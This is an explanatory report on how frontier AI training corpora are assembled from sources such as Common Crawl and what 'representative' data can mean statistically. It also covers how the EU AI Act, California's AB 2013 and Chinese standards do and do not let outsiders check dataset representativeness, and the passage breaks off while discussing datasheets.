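# Can outsiders verify that frontier AI models were trained on representative data?

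## How training corpora are built and what "representative" means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Its abilities come largely from its training corpus, which is all the data the model learns from after the developer has selected, filtered and weighted it. Developers usually describe this data as broad, multilingual and diverse, and the European Union's AI Act requires the training data of certain high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Few developers publish the corpus, so outside researchers, auditors, regulators and litigants usually have only the developer's description and the finished model from which to judge whether the description is true. The answer matters to people whose languages and subjects are scarce in the data, because models tend to serve them worse, and to anyone who must enforce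 a legal duty or choose a product based on such a description. Verification is difficult partly because outsiders lack access to the data and partly because "representative" has several meanings, and a corpus can satisfy one but not another.

### From a web page to the model

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, most corpora contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens.

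Much of that text starts out in Common Crawl, a free and regularly updated archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit of the same name. Its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages. In a 2024 report on 47 language models, the Mozilla Foundation found that the developers of 64% of them had used at least one filtered version of the archive. A dataset made by extracting, labelling and filtering Common Crawl pages is called a derived corpus. C4, an early one from Google, has 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents, and the public release of RefinedWeb has 600 billion tokens in 968 million documents, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026).

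Developers can filter only the pages that Common Crawl has already archived. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer there, described the crawl as a stratified sample in reply to a question from Allison (2024) on the organisation's mailing list (*URL seeds?*). Each registered domain (bbc.com, say) is a stratum, and the domain's "harmonic centrality" rank sets how many of its pages the crawler samples. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula for this score as H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over all other domains u, where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two domains. A domain one link away from four others and two links away from ten more scores 4 + 5 = 9. Common Crawl prefers this score to PageRank, the older measure in which a page's rank depends on the rank of the pages linking to it, because spammers find it harder to inflate with networks of fake links.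 However, a site that only a few sites in its own small language link to is far from most of the web, so its rank will tend to be low and its quota of pages small.

The addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. When Hugo (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, asked whether the database of addresses was public, Nagel replied that it was not. An outsider can therefore learn how the sample was designed and download it, but cannot calculate a particular page's chance of being included.

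No one can say what fraction of the web Common Crawl's archive holds, either. Behrendt (2022), in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, asked for a rough percentage, and Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that the question has no answer. Servers create many pages on request, customised by the reader's location, cookies and the time of day, so the web has had no definite boundary for about twenty years. When Allison (2025) asked again in *CC as % of the web?*, Thompson put the share at "0%, to quite a few decimal places". In the 2022 thread, Greg Lindahl, who had worked on the search engine blekko's crawler, added that he had once tried and failed to devise a measure of how good that crawler's choices were. He also wanted an independent check on Common Crawl's ranking, and Nagel agreed.

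*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) proposes estimating a more modest quantity, a crawl's coverage, using only the archive's successive crawls. The simplest model behind such estimates, which Common Crawl summarised in July 2026, treats pages as balls in an urn. Each month a fraction α of the addresses survives, and the crawler draws a fraction c of the pages then in the urn. A page from one crawl therefore reappears k months later with probability c × α^k. If 40% of January's pages reappear in February and 32% in March, then α is 32/40 = 0.8 and c is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The model wrongly assumes that every page has the same chance of selection, when the crawler samples more pages from some domains than from others according to their rank. The estimate of c is also only a share of the pages the crawler could have drawn.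 This excludes pages behind a login and so, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* points out, much of social media.

Common Crawl (2024) also wrote that its data "has always been biased towards English content", and began asking speakers of other languages to send in the addresses of sites for it to crawl. It cuts off files at 5 MiB, up from 1 MiB before March 2025. In *Common Crawl Foundation*, its executive director, Skrenta (2026), still gives the goal as a dataset "representative of the open web", the same population that Thompson says has no total.

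The next step is text extraction, in which software strips out the markup, menus and scripts and keeps the prose. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 82.68 TiB of compressed raw pages and 5.69 TiB of extracted text, about 7% as much. Some builders of derived corpora use Common Crawl's extracted text, while others run their own extractor over the raw pages. Extractors will differ in whether they treat a comment thread, a table or a recipe's list of ingredients as content.

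Language identification software then assigns each piece of text a language label, usually with a confidence score, and the builder sets a threshold. C4, an English-only corpus, includes only pages that its classifier scored as English with at least 99% confidence. In a multilingual corpus, the label also determines which language's filters the page goes through next and which language's total it counts toward. All later figures for language shares therefore depend on these labels, which are much less reliable for small languages than for large ones.

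Developers remove both exact and near duplicates because repetition wastes computation and encourages a model to memorise. To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and discards repeats. To find near-copies, it breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words, divides the number of runs that two documents share by the number that appear in either, and drops one of the pair if the ratio passes a chosen level. Removing duplicates also changes what the corpus could be representative of. A press release reprinted by a thousand sites appears a thousand times on the web but counts once in the corpus, which therefore describes something closer to the set of distinct things people have written.

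Quality filtering involves the most judgement. Some filters are rules. C4's builders, for example, kept only lines ending in a terminal punctuation mark, which is reasonable for English prose but works poorly for Thai, which mostly doesn't use full stops. Other filters are classifiers. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a reference collection, which included Wikipedia and books, from raw Common Crawl pages, and then favoured pages that scored as similar to the reference. "Quality" here means resemblance to text the developer had already chosen as good.

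The developer then mixes the surviving web text with other material. The open corpus Dolma, for example, adds books, code, academic papers, forums and social media to its web pages. Commercial developers can also add text licensed from publishers, conversations with their own users, and synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Synthetic data makes the makeup of a corpus harder to measure. If a model translates a million English pages into Swahili, the Swahili share of the corpus goes up, but the translations contain the same events, places and opinions as the English pages.

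The last step is setting the sampling weights, which determine how often training draws on each source relative to its size. Suppose a corpus has 900 tokens of English and 100 of Swahili, so Swahili's share is 10%. If the developer trains the model on the Swahili three times for each pass over the English, the model trains on 900 English tokens and 300 Swahili ones, and Swahili's share rises to 300/1,200, or 25%. The sources and documents are the same in both cases, and the additional Swahili tokens are repeats of the original 100.

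The effect was large for GPT-3. Filtered Common Crawl supplied over 80% of its training tokens, according to the Mozilla report, but roughly 60% of the mix by training weight, according to Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*. The other sources therefore supplied less than a fifth of the tokens but had about two fifths of the weight, so OpenAI's training process drew on each of their tokens, on average, at least two and a half times as often as on a Common Crawl token. Anyone who estimated the mix from the sources' sizes alone would have overestimated Common Crawl's share by about twenty percentage points.

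### What "representative" can mean

Statisticians had argued about the word "representative" for a century before anyone applied it to language models. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the argument to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a carefully designed partial count could stand in for a full census. Some colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population, with the same proportions. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman shifted the emphasis from the sample itself to how it was drawn. If every member of a population has a known chance of selection, a statistician can take a lopsided sample, weight each answer to account for that chance, and still get sound estimates for the whole.

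Neyman's approach cannot be used for a web corpus because nobody knows the probability that a given person's words reached a public page, were crawled, and passed the filters. That leaves the older approach of comparing the make-up of the sample with that of the population on whatever characteristics can be observed, and here the several meanings of "representative" begin to cause problems.

Between 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on how writers used the phrase "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) summarises the meanings they found, which included unsupported praise for the data, the absence of any selective force, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, and coverage of the population's variety. Kruskal and Mosteller preferred to treat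 the phrase as vague and then specify how the sampling worked. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that the older usages persist. Of 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, 66 appealed to coverage, 15 appealed to the miniature, and 10 simply asserted that the data was representative.

In its simplest form, coverage means that a group or language appears in the data, whatever its share. A developer can meet that standard for a hundred languages with one page in each, so a buyer learns little from a claim of coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest stronger measures based on diversity, such as Shannon entropy, −Σ s ln s, where s is each group's share of the data. A corpus with three languages at 60%, 30% and 10% scores 0.90, while an even three-way split scores 1.10, the maximum for three languages. Neither score depends on how many people speak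 each language.

Proportionality means that the shares in the data match the shares in a target population, meaning the people, languages or texts the dataset is supposed to represent. This is Kiaer's miniature, and it is probably what most readers take a claim of "representative" data to mean. Fitness for a purpose is separate and means that the data is good enough for its intended use.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used US census records to measure the consequences of choosing between coverage and proportionality. They fitted models to predict Californians' income from age, education, hours worked and similar facts. One training sample of about 31,000 people was a miniature, with age, sex and race in the same proportions as in the state. The other, a coverage sample of the same size, favoured unusual people by giving those in sparse regions of the data a higher chance of selection. On other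 Californians the miniature did better, with a mean squared error of 0.792 against 0.832. The coverage sample did better on fairness between White residents (62.2% of the data) and Native Americans (0.9%). With that sample, the gap between the predictions for Native Americans and the predictions overall was 0.164 on their measure, against 0.240 with the miniature. When they applied the models to 49 other states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample gave the better predictions in 41 of the 50 places. Neither sample was "the representative one", because the miniature gave the lower average error in California while the coverage sample would usually have been better for a product used across the whole country. These were small linear models on tidy survey data, so we can infer little about language models from the size of the effects, but the conflict between the two aims does not depend on the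 kind of model.

A language's share of a text corpus also doesn't determine how much text there is in that language. A language with 0.1% of the world's speakers would get 200 million tokens in a perfectly proportional corpus of 200 billion tokens, and 20 billion in an equally proportional corpus of 20 trillion. A model could plausibly learn to write the language well from the larger corpus and badly from the smaller. Chasalow and Levy make a related observation about the phrase "representation bias", which some writers use for a sample out of proportion to its population and others for a perfectly proportional sample whose small groups still get worse results.

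A corpus can also be proportional on one characteristic but not on another. Kiaer compared his sample to a small barrel whose contents matched those of a large barrel from whichever direction one probed. Chasalow and Levy call this ideal universal representativeness and point out that it is impossible, because a sample would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables. A corpus might contain the right share of Spanish but take nearly all of it from Spain. Even if it matched on language and country, it might still contain a disproportionate amount of writing by younger men, as much of Common Crawl does. The 2025 article *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* objects that defining representativeness as resemblance to the population, as is done in epidemiology, leaves open which characteristics have to match.

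The target population can also be partly wishful thinking. In 1929 Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana. They had looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but also one with a small Black and foreign-born population, which they conceded was unusual for an American industrial city. They left Black residents out of their results. Newspapers treated the book as a portrait of the nation. Chasalow and Levy use the case to show how much authority the word "representative" carries when nobody has said what the sample represents.

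### Measuring the distance to a target

Once there is a stated target, comparing the corpus with it takes only arithmetic. A common measure for shares is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the corpus's share and the target's share in each category.

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The result runs from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. It equals the smallest fraction of the corpus that one would have to replace to match the target. For the corpus with language shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a target of 20%, 30% and 50%, the differences are 40, 0 and 40 points. Half their sum is 40 points, so the distance is 0.40. If the target is instead 60%, 25% and 15%, the differences are 0, 5 and 5 points, and the distance is 0.05. An auditor who allowed a distance of up to 0.10 would fail the same corpus against the first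 target and pass it against the second.

The choice of categories also affects the distance. If the auditor merges the second and third languages into "other", the corpus and the second target both become 60/40, and the distance between them falls to zero. Merging categories can never increase the distance, so reporting only "English" and "other languages" gives the lowest distance of any breakdown that lists English separately. The distance also changes very little when small languages are missing. Replacing a language whose target share is 0.1% with more text in a larger one moves the distance by 0.001, so a corpus could omit fifty such languages and still be within 0.05 of the target. Even when the distance is low, auditors therefore also need to check which languages are missing.

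Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use other metrics, including the Wasserstein or "earth mover" distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. It suits quantities such as hours worked, where 39 is closer to 40 than to 10. Using it for languages requires first deciding how far Portuguese is from Spanish and how far both are from Thai. Total variation doesn't require this because it treats every mismatch as equally bad.

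None of this settles which target is right. A general-purpose model has at least three candidates, which differ widely, for example in their share of English.

The first is the world's speakers. By common estimates, about one and a half billion people speak English, a little under a fifth of humanity, but only about one person in twenty has it as a first language. Many people speak two or three languages, so the shares of all speakers add up to more than 100%, and total variation distance requires shares that add up to exactly 100%. Counting only first languages fixes this, but it leaves out the English used by hundreds of millions of people who work or study in it as a second language.

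Web text is the second. By the usual counts, English accounts for 40 to 50 percent of web pages, but those counts depend on which pages the counter can see and on automatic language labels. There is no "entire web" to compare a corpus with. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), written for engineers who certify safety-critical products, notes that if the distribution of a population is unknown, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents it. So when a developer says its corpus is representative of the web, neither the developer nor an outsider can measure the population it refers to. A narrower claim, such as "representative of the pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 archive", could be checked.

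The third is the people who use the model. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with language models on one website in 2023. English made up 76.3% of them, against an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese made up 1.8%, against 19.4%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each, although Arabic's estimated 5.2% share of internet users would correspond to about 31 conversations. The gaps are much too wide to be sampling accidents, but both sets of figures have weaknesses. The users of one enthusiasts' site in 2023 are a poor guide to the more than a billion people who use AI now. The internet figures, which the paper credits to the International Telecommunication Union, must also rest on assumptions, because the agency counts people online by country, and dividing them by language requires guesses about what people in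 each country speak. Companies know their own users' languages exactly but seldom publish them.

The distance between two distributions is at least as large as the gap on any one category, so the English shares alone give a minimum distance. A corpus that is 45% English, about the share on the web, is at least 0.19 from the estimated shares of internet users and at least 0.31 from the chat sample. No corpus can be close to all of these targets at once. The users' shares are also a circular target, because people who get poor answers in Hindi will either switch to English or stop using the model, and the next count of users will then seem to justify the data that caused the shift.

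### The parts of a testable claim

The survey statistician Leslie Kish thought the term "representative sampling" was best avoided, and he required a population to be defined by its content, units, extent and time. *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)* repeats his example of a consumer survey covering all persons, in family units, in the United States, in 1965. Similarly, an outsider could test a claim that a training corpus is representative only if the claim specifies a target, a unit of measurement, a tolerance, and the stage of the corpus it describes.

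The target has to be specific enough for two people to look up the same numbers. "Our users" would be specific enough with a month and a published table of languages. For "the world's languages", the developer would have to say whether second languages count. The target needs a date because populations and the web change.

The unit used to measure a corpus can reverse a comparison. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* lists BookCorpus, a collection of novels, at 74 million documents and Wikipedia at 6.4 million, which makes BookCorpus more than eleven times as large. But BookCorpus has only 1.28 billion tokens, less than a third of Wikipedia's 4.3 billion. Its "documents" average about 17 tokens, so they are evidently single sentences. Token counts are also skewed, because the software that cuts text into tokens usually splits words from languages that are rare in its data into more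 pieces. If English took 1.25 tokens a word and Swahili 2, the 900 English and 100 Swahili tokens in the earlier example would be 720 and 50 words, and Swahili's share would drop from 10% to 6.5%.

A tolerance is how far the corpus may be from the target before the claim is false. Without one, a developer can call any gap small. The tolerance also has to be wider than the noise in the test. An auditor who draws 600 random documents from a corpus that perfectly matches a three-language target will typically still measure a distance of about 0.02 by chance, and more with a hundred languages.

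The stage at which a language's share is measured matters because shares shift at every step between the crawl and the model. Suppose a crawl contains 900 English tokens and 100 Swahili tokens, a quality filter keeps half of the English and a fifth of the Swahili, and the developer then triples the weight of the remaining Swahili. Filtering leaves 450 English tokens and 20 Swahili tokens, which lowers the Swahili share from 10% to 4.3%, and weighting then raises it to 11.8%. A developer could truthfully report any of these three figures as the Swahili share of its data, but only the last describes what the model trained on. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that developers keep a tamper-evident log of such steps: where each component of the corpus came from, how they removed duplicates and filtered, which version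 of the dataset entered training, and a training configuration complete enough to reproduce the run, which would have to include the sampling weights.

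## What the law requires providers to show

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to train and test them on representative data. These are systems used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of a regulated product. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other products, must describe their training data but need not show that it is representative. Frontier models are general-purpose models, so their developers are mostly required only to describe their data. Lawyers disagree about whether the requirement for representative data covers a frontier model's training data once another company builds, say, a hiring tool on the model.

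### Article 10 and high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 3 requires data for training, validation (comparing versions during development) and testing to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". That last phrase seems to cover only errors and completeness, so a provider with unrepresentative data could not defend itself by showing that it had tried hard. It could still argue that its data was sufficiently representative, because the Act sets no threshold. The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page omits "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", but it has no legal force.

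Article 10 supplies a target for testing whether data are representative, but no tolerance or unit. The provider must judge its data in view of the system's intended purpose, and the data must have the right statistical properties for the people on whom customers will use the system. Paragraph 4 also requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use. For a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Belgium, the target population is therefore something like the people who apply for those jobs, which is far easier to define than "the web". The provider can also combine data sets to meet the criteria, so one can supply the French-language CVs that another lacks.

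Article 10 doesn't settle whether the data should match that population's proportions or deliberately overrepresent its small groups. These two aims conflicted in Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's experiment on Californian incomes, and a provider could defend either kind of sample as "sufficiently representative".

Paragraph 2 lists the practices that providers must follow in managing their data, and three of them bear on representativeness. Suppose the company behind the nursing tool trains it on ten years of a hospital group's hiring records. Under point (d), it must formulate its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". It might write that the records represent future applicants and that past shortlisting measures suitability. The second assumption is doubtful, since the records show whom recruiters chose, and writing it down lets an inspector challenge it. Under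 point (f), the company must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. That would happen here if the tool's shortlists entered next year's training records. Under point (h), it must identify any gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. It might find that very few past applicants held foreign diplomas.

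An outsider could test statements as specific as these, but Article 10 doesn't require the company to publish them. The European Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that providers must demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasonable request. Article 10 doesn't give rejected applicants or researchers the right to make such a request.

Checking for ethnic bias often requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The July 2026 amendments replaced Article 10's paragraph on this with a new Article 4a. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lets providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the amendments extend this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models.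 A frontier developer therefore has a clearer legal basis for checking who appears in its corpus. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that developers have no duty to use it.

The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards meant to support them were late. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of products already under EU safety law. The original date for hiring tools was 2 August 2026. According to Orrick, systems already on the market before the new date fall under the rules only if they are later substantially modified. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and is never substantially modified could therefore stay outside Article 10 indefinitely,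 unless its maker intends it for public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030.

### What developers of general-purpose models must document

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four. Developers must keep technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. They must also inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. None of the four duties sets a standard for the data itself.

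The Act's *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the minimum content of the technical documentation. The developer must describe the type and provenance of the data, how it obtained, selected and filtered the data, the number of data points, and their "scope and main characteristics". It must also describe how it checks for unsuitable sources and, where applicable, for "identifiable biases". These last items come closest to Article 10, but they concern the developer's methods, not the condition of the data. A developer that found a great deal of bias and trained on the data anyway could still complete the documentation truthfully.

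The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for this documentation, but the form's wording is weaker still. In the entries on unsuitable data and on bias, the developer describes "any methods implemented in data acquisition or processing, if any", so a developer with no methods can write that it has none. The form's examples of unsuitable data are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data whose use would be unlawful. The list is open-ended, but none of its examples concerns material missing from the corpus.

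The form also shows who receives each item. Combined with the template for the public summary, which the Commission issued separately, it produces this division:

| Information about the data | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Companies building on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of source, such as web crawls, user data and synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and filtering methods | Yes | Yes | Only measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
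| Amount of data | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | Not on the form | One of three ranges |
| Languages and regions | General description, about 200 words | Not on the form | Description in words |
| Methods used against bias, if any | Yes, about 200 words | Not on the form | No |
| Share of each language | No | No | No |

The standard documentation for the AI Office has no field for the share of each language in the training data, even though the Office's staff must keep what they receive confidential. The Office can request further information, but the standard documentation alone would not show whether a corpus is 2% or 12% Arabic.

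### The public summary

Everyone outside the developer and the authorities has to rely on the public summary. Every provider must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). This includes providers of open-source models, although the Act exempts them from much of the other documentation if their models pose no systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary.

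For text, the provider ticks one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, so a language that makes up 0.1% of a corpus in that range could have anywhere from 1 million to 10 billion tokens. The figure describes the data after pre-processing and before training. Specifying the stage is useful, but the figure excludes the sampling weights, which nearly tripled Swahili's share in the earlier example.

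The provider describes the languages "covered by the training data", focusing on the EU's official languages, but this is only a claim of coverage. The provider describes other characteristics, such as national, regional or demographic ones, only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

The template's most concrete field is a list of the web domains that the provider's crawlers scraped. Large providers must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, and small and medium-sized firms the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Country endings such as .pl or .ke would give some idea of geography, though a .com site can be in any language. The template doesn't require the amount taken from each domain, so outsiders couldn't calculate what share of the data each one supplied. Listing only the top domains also makes sites in small languages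 less likely to appear, because they tend to be smaller.

The list excludes ready-made datasets that the provider downloaded. The template treats Common Crawl snapshots as "publicly available datasets", for which the provider gives a name, a link and, if it used only part of the dataset, its general approach to selecting that part. For the many models trained on filtered Common Crawl, the summary would therefore link to the whole archive without showing which pages the provider kept. The provider has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same modality, such as text, used in training. A provider that used 5 trillion tokens of public text could leave out the name of any text dataset under 150 billion tokens. Most collections devoted to a single small language would be well below that threshold, although the general description of the unnamed datasets may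 mention their languages.

The notice states that providers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources". One stated purpose of the summary is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, so that they can guard against discrimination and respect linguistic and cultural diversity. A company can make only a rough assessment from a list of languages that omits each one's share of the data. It could learn that Maltese is absent, but not whether there is enough Maltese or whether the Maltese came from newspapers or machine translation.

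The Commission defends the limits as a way to protect trade secrets. Recital 107, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" in scope rather than technically detailed, and that takes account of confidential business information. The Commission says it weighed the rights on each side and required specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law, such as copyright. It wanted to keep confidential how providers curate data and train their models. On the same reasoning, it requires little description of licensed data, because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about the use, and more description of public datasets, because their contents are already public.

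Critics reply that this keeps the most important information secret. The Open Data Institute (ODI), in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, argues that transparency rules should cover the aspects of development that most affect the real world, and that many of these are data practices. The Commission's argument is strong for filtering recipes and sampling weights, which a competitor could copy, but weaker for a table of each language's share of the data. Such a table doesn't reveal sources or filters, and it probably helps a competitor less than a list of the domains most worth scraping, which the Commission already requires providers to publish. Secrecy also can't explain why the AI Office's form has no field for these shares, since the Act binds the Office to confidentiality. A likelier explanation is that the drafters were thinking mainly of copyright holders, who need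 to know whether a developer used a particular work, regardless of the proportions of the overall dataset.

### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Both sets of duties apply when a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through such a case with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They describe an abstract system in which another company's model, with no further training, reads CVs and job descriptions, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and a human recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. The firm that builds the tool is therefore the provider of a high-risk system and must comply with Articles 9 to 15, although it has never seen the pretraining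 corpus.

The Act's text supports arguments both for and against applying Article 10 to that corpus. Paragraph 1 covers high-risk systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data", which arguably includes a system whose every score comes from a trained model. Article 10 contains no exemption for data that somebody else collected. Article 25 also requires the firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to "fully comply" with the Act. This requirement would matter less if the firm's duties covered only its own data.

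However, paragraph 6 limits the duty to testing data when a system's development does not use training techniques, and a firm that only writes instructions for a finished model does no training. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which translates the Act into 43 machine-checkable criteria, also reads the duty narrowly. It argues that a company using a third party's model should rely on the developer's documentation and pass it on, and that the company usually doesn't have to document the model's training corpus. This is a persuasive argument against requiring a record of every web page. But it concerns a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system, and the maker of a hiring tool has the heavier duties of a provider.

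*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), by a group of legal scholars, leaves open how far back Article 10 goes. It suggests that point (b) of Article 10(2), on the origin of data and the original purpose of collecting personal data, could cover the personal data used to train the underlying model, depending on what "training data" means. Punzi and colleagues put final responsibility on the firm that builds the tool and focus on how little information it may have to meet that responsibility. The Commission hasn't resolved the matter. Its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, as Duball describes them in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, help companies determine whether a system is high-risk, which is a separate question.

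The narrower view is easier to apply, because it is hard to say what it would mean for trillions of tokens of web text to be representative of Belgian nurses. But if a model has learned from mostly English text to prefer CVs written the way English speakers write them, on this view Article 10 would not require anyone to examine the text that caused the problem. The only safeguard would then be the firm's testing data, which the firm controls and which must be representative on either view. The firm could, for example, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or the language of a diploma and compare the scores. Such a test can reveal that the model treats applicants unequally, but not whether the corpus is the reason.

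If the firm needs to know about the corpus, it has a legal right to only limited information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the developer to disclose, at minimum, the type and provenance of the data and the methods of curation. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must also answer requests for further information necessary for the firm's compliance, normally within 14 days, but it can withhold trade secrets. A national authority inspecting the hiring tool may learn more about the model's data than the firm, which has to prove the tool lawful, because the authority can go through the AI Office to obtain the developer's description of languages and regions and its methods against bias.

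The written agreement could give the firm more. The text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page covers information, capabilities and technical access, but leaves the details to the two companies. A frontier developer with many thousands of customers has little reason to negotiate with one small firm. The AI Office may recommend model contract terms, but according to Punzi and colleagues it had not yet published them. A firm that adapts a finished product, such as a chatbot, into a hiring tool has a stronger claim. Since the July 2026 amendments, the original provider must supply technical documentation, known limitations and targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

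A developer that disclaims high-risk uses might still be subject to Article 10. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses across all relevant materials. Under the draft, a bare disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this rule, Article 10 could sometimes bind the frontier developer itself, the only company able to examine the training corpus.

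### California and China

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires disclosure but sets no standard for the data. Developers of generative AI that the public can use must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering 12 items, including the datasets' sources or owners, any copyrighted or personal material, cleaning and processing, the period of collection, and the use of synthetic data. Developers must also describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which is the closest item to a test of whether the data suit that purpose. No item covers the languages in the data or the people who wrote it. The statute doesn't define how much detail is enough, and it allows estimates and ranges. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first filings from OpenAI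 and Anthropic named no specific dataset.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that forced disclosure takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in breach of the First. It also argued that the statute is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The vagueness and trade-secret arguments pull against each other, because a developer that can satisfy the statute in general terms, as OpenAI and Anthropic evidently thought they could, doesn't have to reveal much worth stealing.

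China's rules come closer to a measurable test, but their thresholds are for unlawful or harmful content, not representativeness. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to take effective steps to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, but don't define diversity. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published basic security requirements that set the thresholds. Providers must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the corpus by hand, and at least 96% must be free of unlawful or harmful content. They must also run keyword or classifier checks on at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of the items checked must pass. If more than 5% of the material sampled from a source is unlawful or harmful, they may not use that source. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025,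 took effect in November 2025.

A 96% pass rate allows at most 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. If the true failure rate is 4%, the sample rate will fall within about 0.6 percentage points of it 19 times in 20, whether the corpus has a million documents or ten billion. By also recording each sampled document's language, a reviewer could estimate the share of a language that makes up 10% of the corpus to within about one point. TC260 requires several sources for each language and a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign material, but it sets no figure for either, and its pass rates apply only to content the state wants kept out.

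## Standards for documenting datasets

Most of the laws above let developers decide how to describe their data. Researchers have been designing standard forms for documenting datasets since 2018, and European standards bodies are now writing rules on data quality that companies could follow to comply with Article 10. Developers of closed frontier models don't have to fill in the researchers' forms, so most of the evidence on how well the forms work comes from open datasets.

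### What the forms cover

The best-known form of documentation is the datasheet, which *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapted from electronics, where manufacturers publish test results and operating limits for every component. Dataset creators state whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, answer the question "Is the sample representative of the larger set (e.g., geographic coverage)?" They must then describe how they verified that it is, or explain why it is not. They also list any subpopulations they have identified, such as age groups, with the distribution of each.

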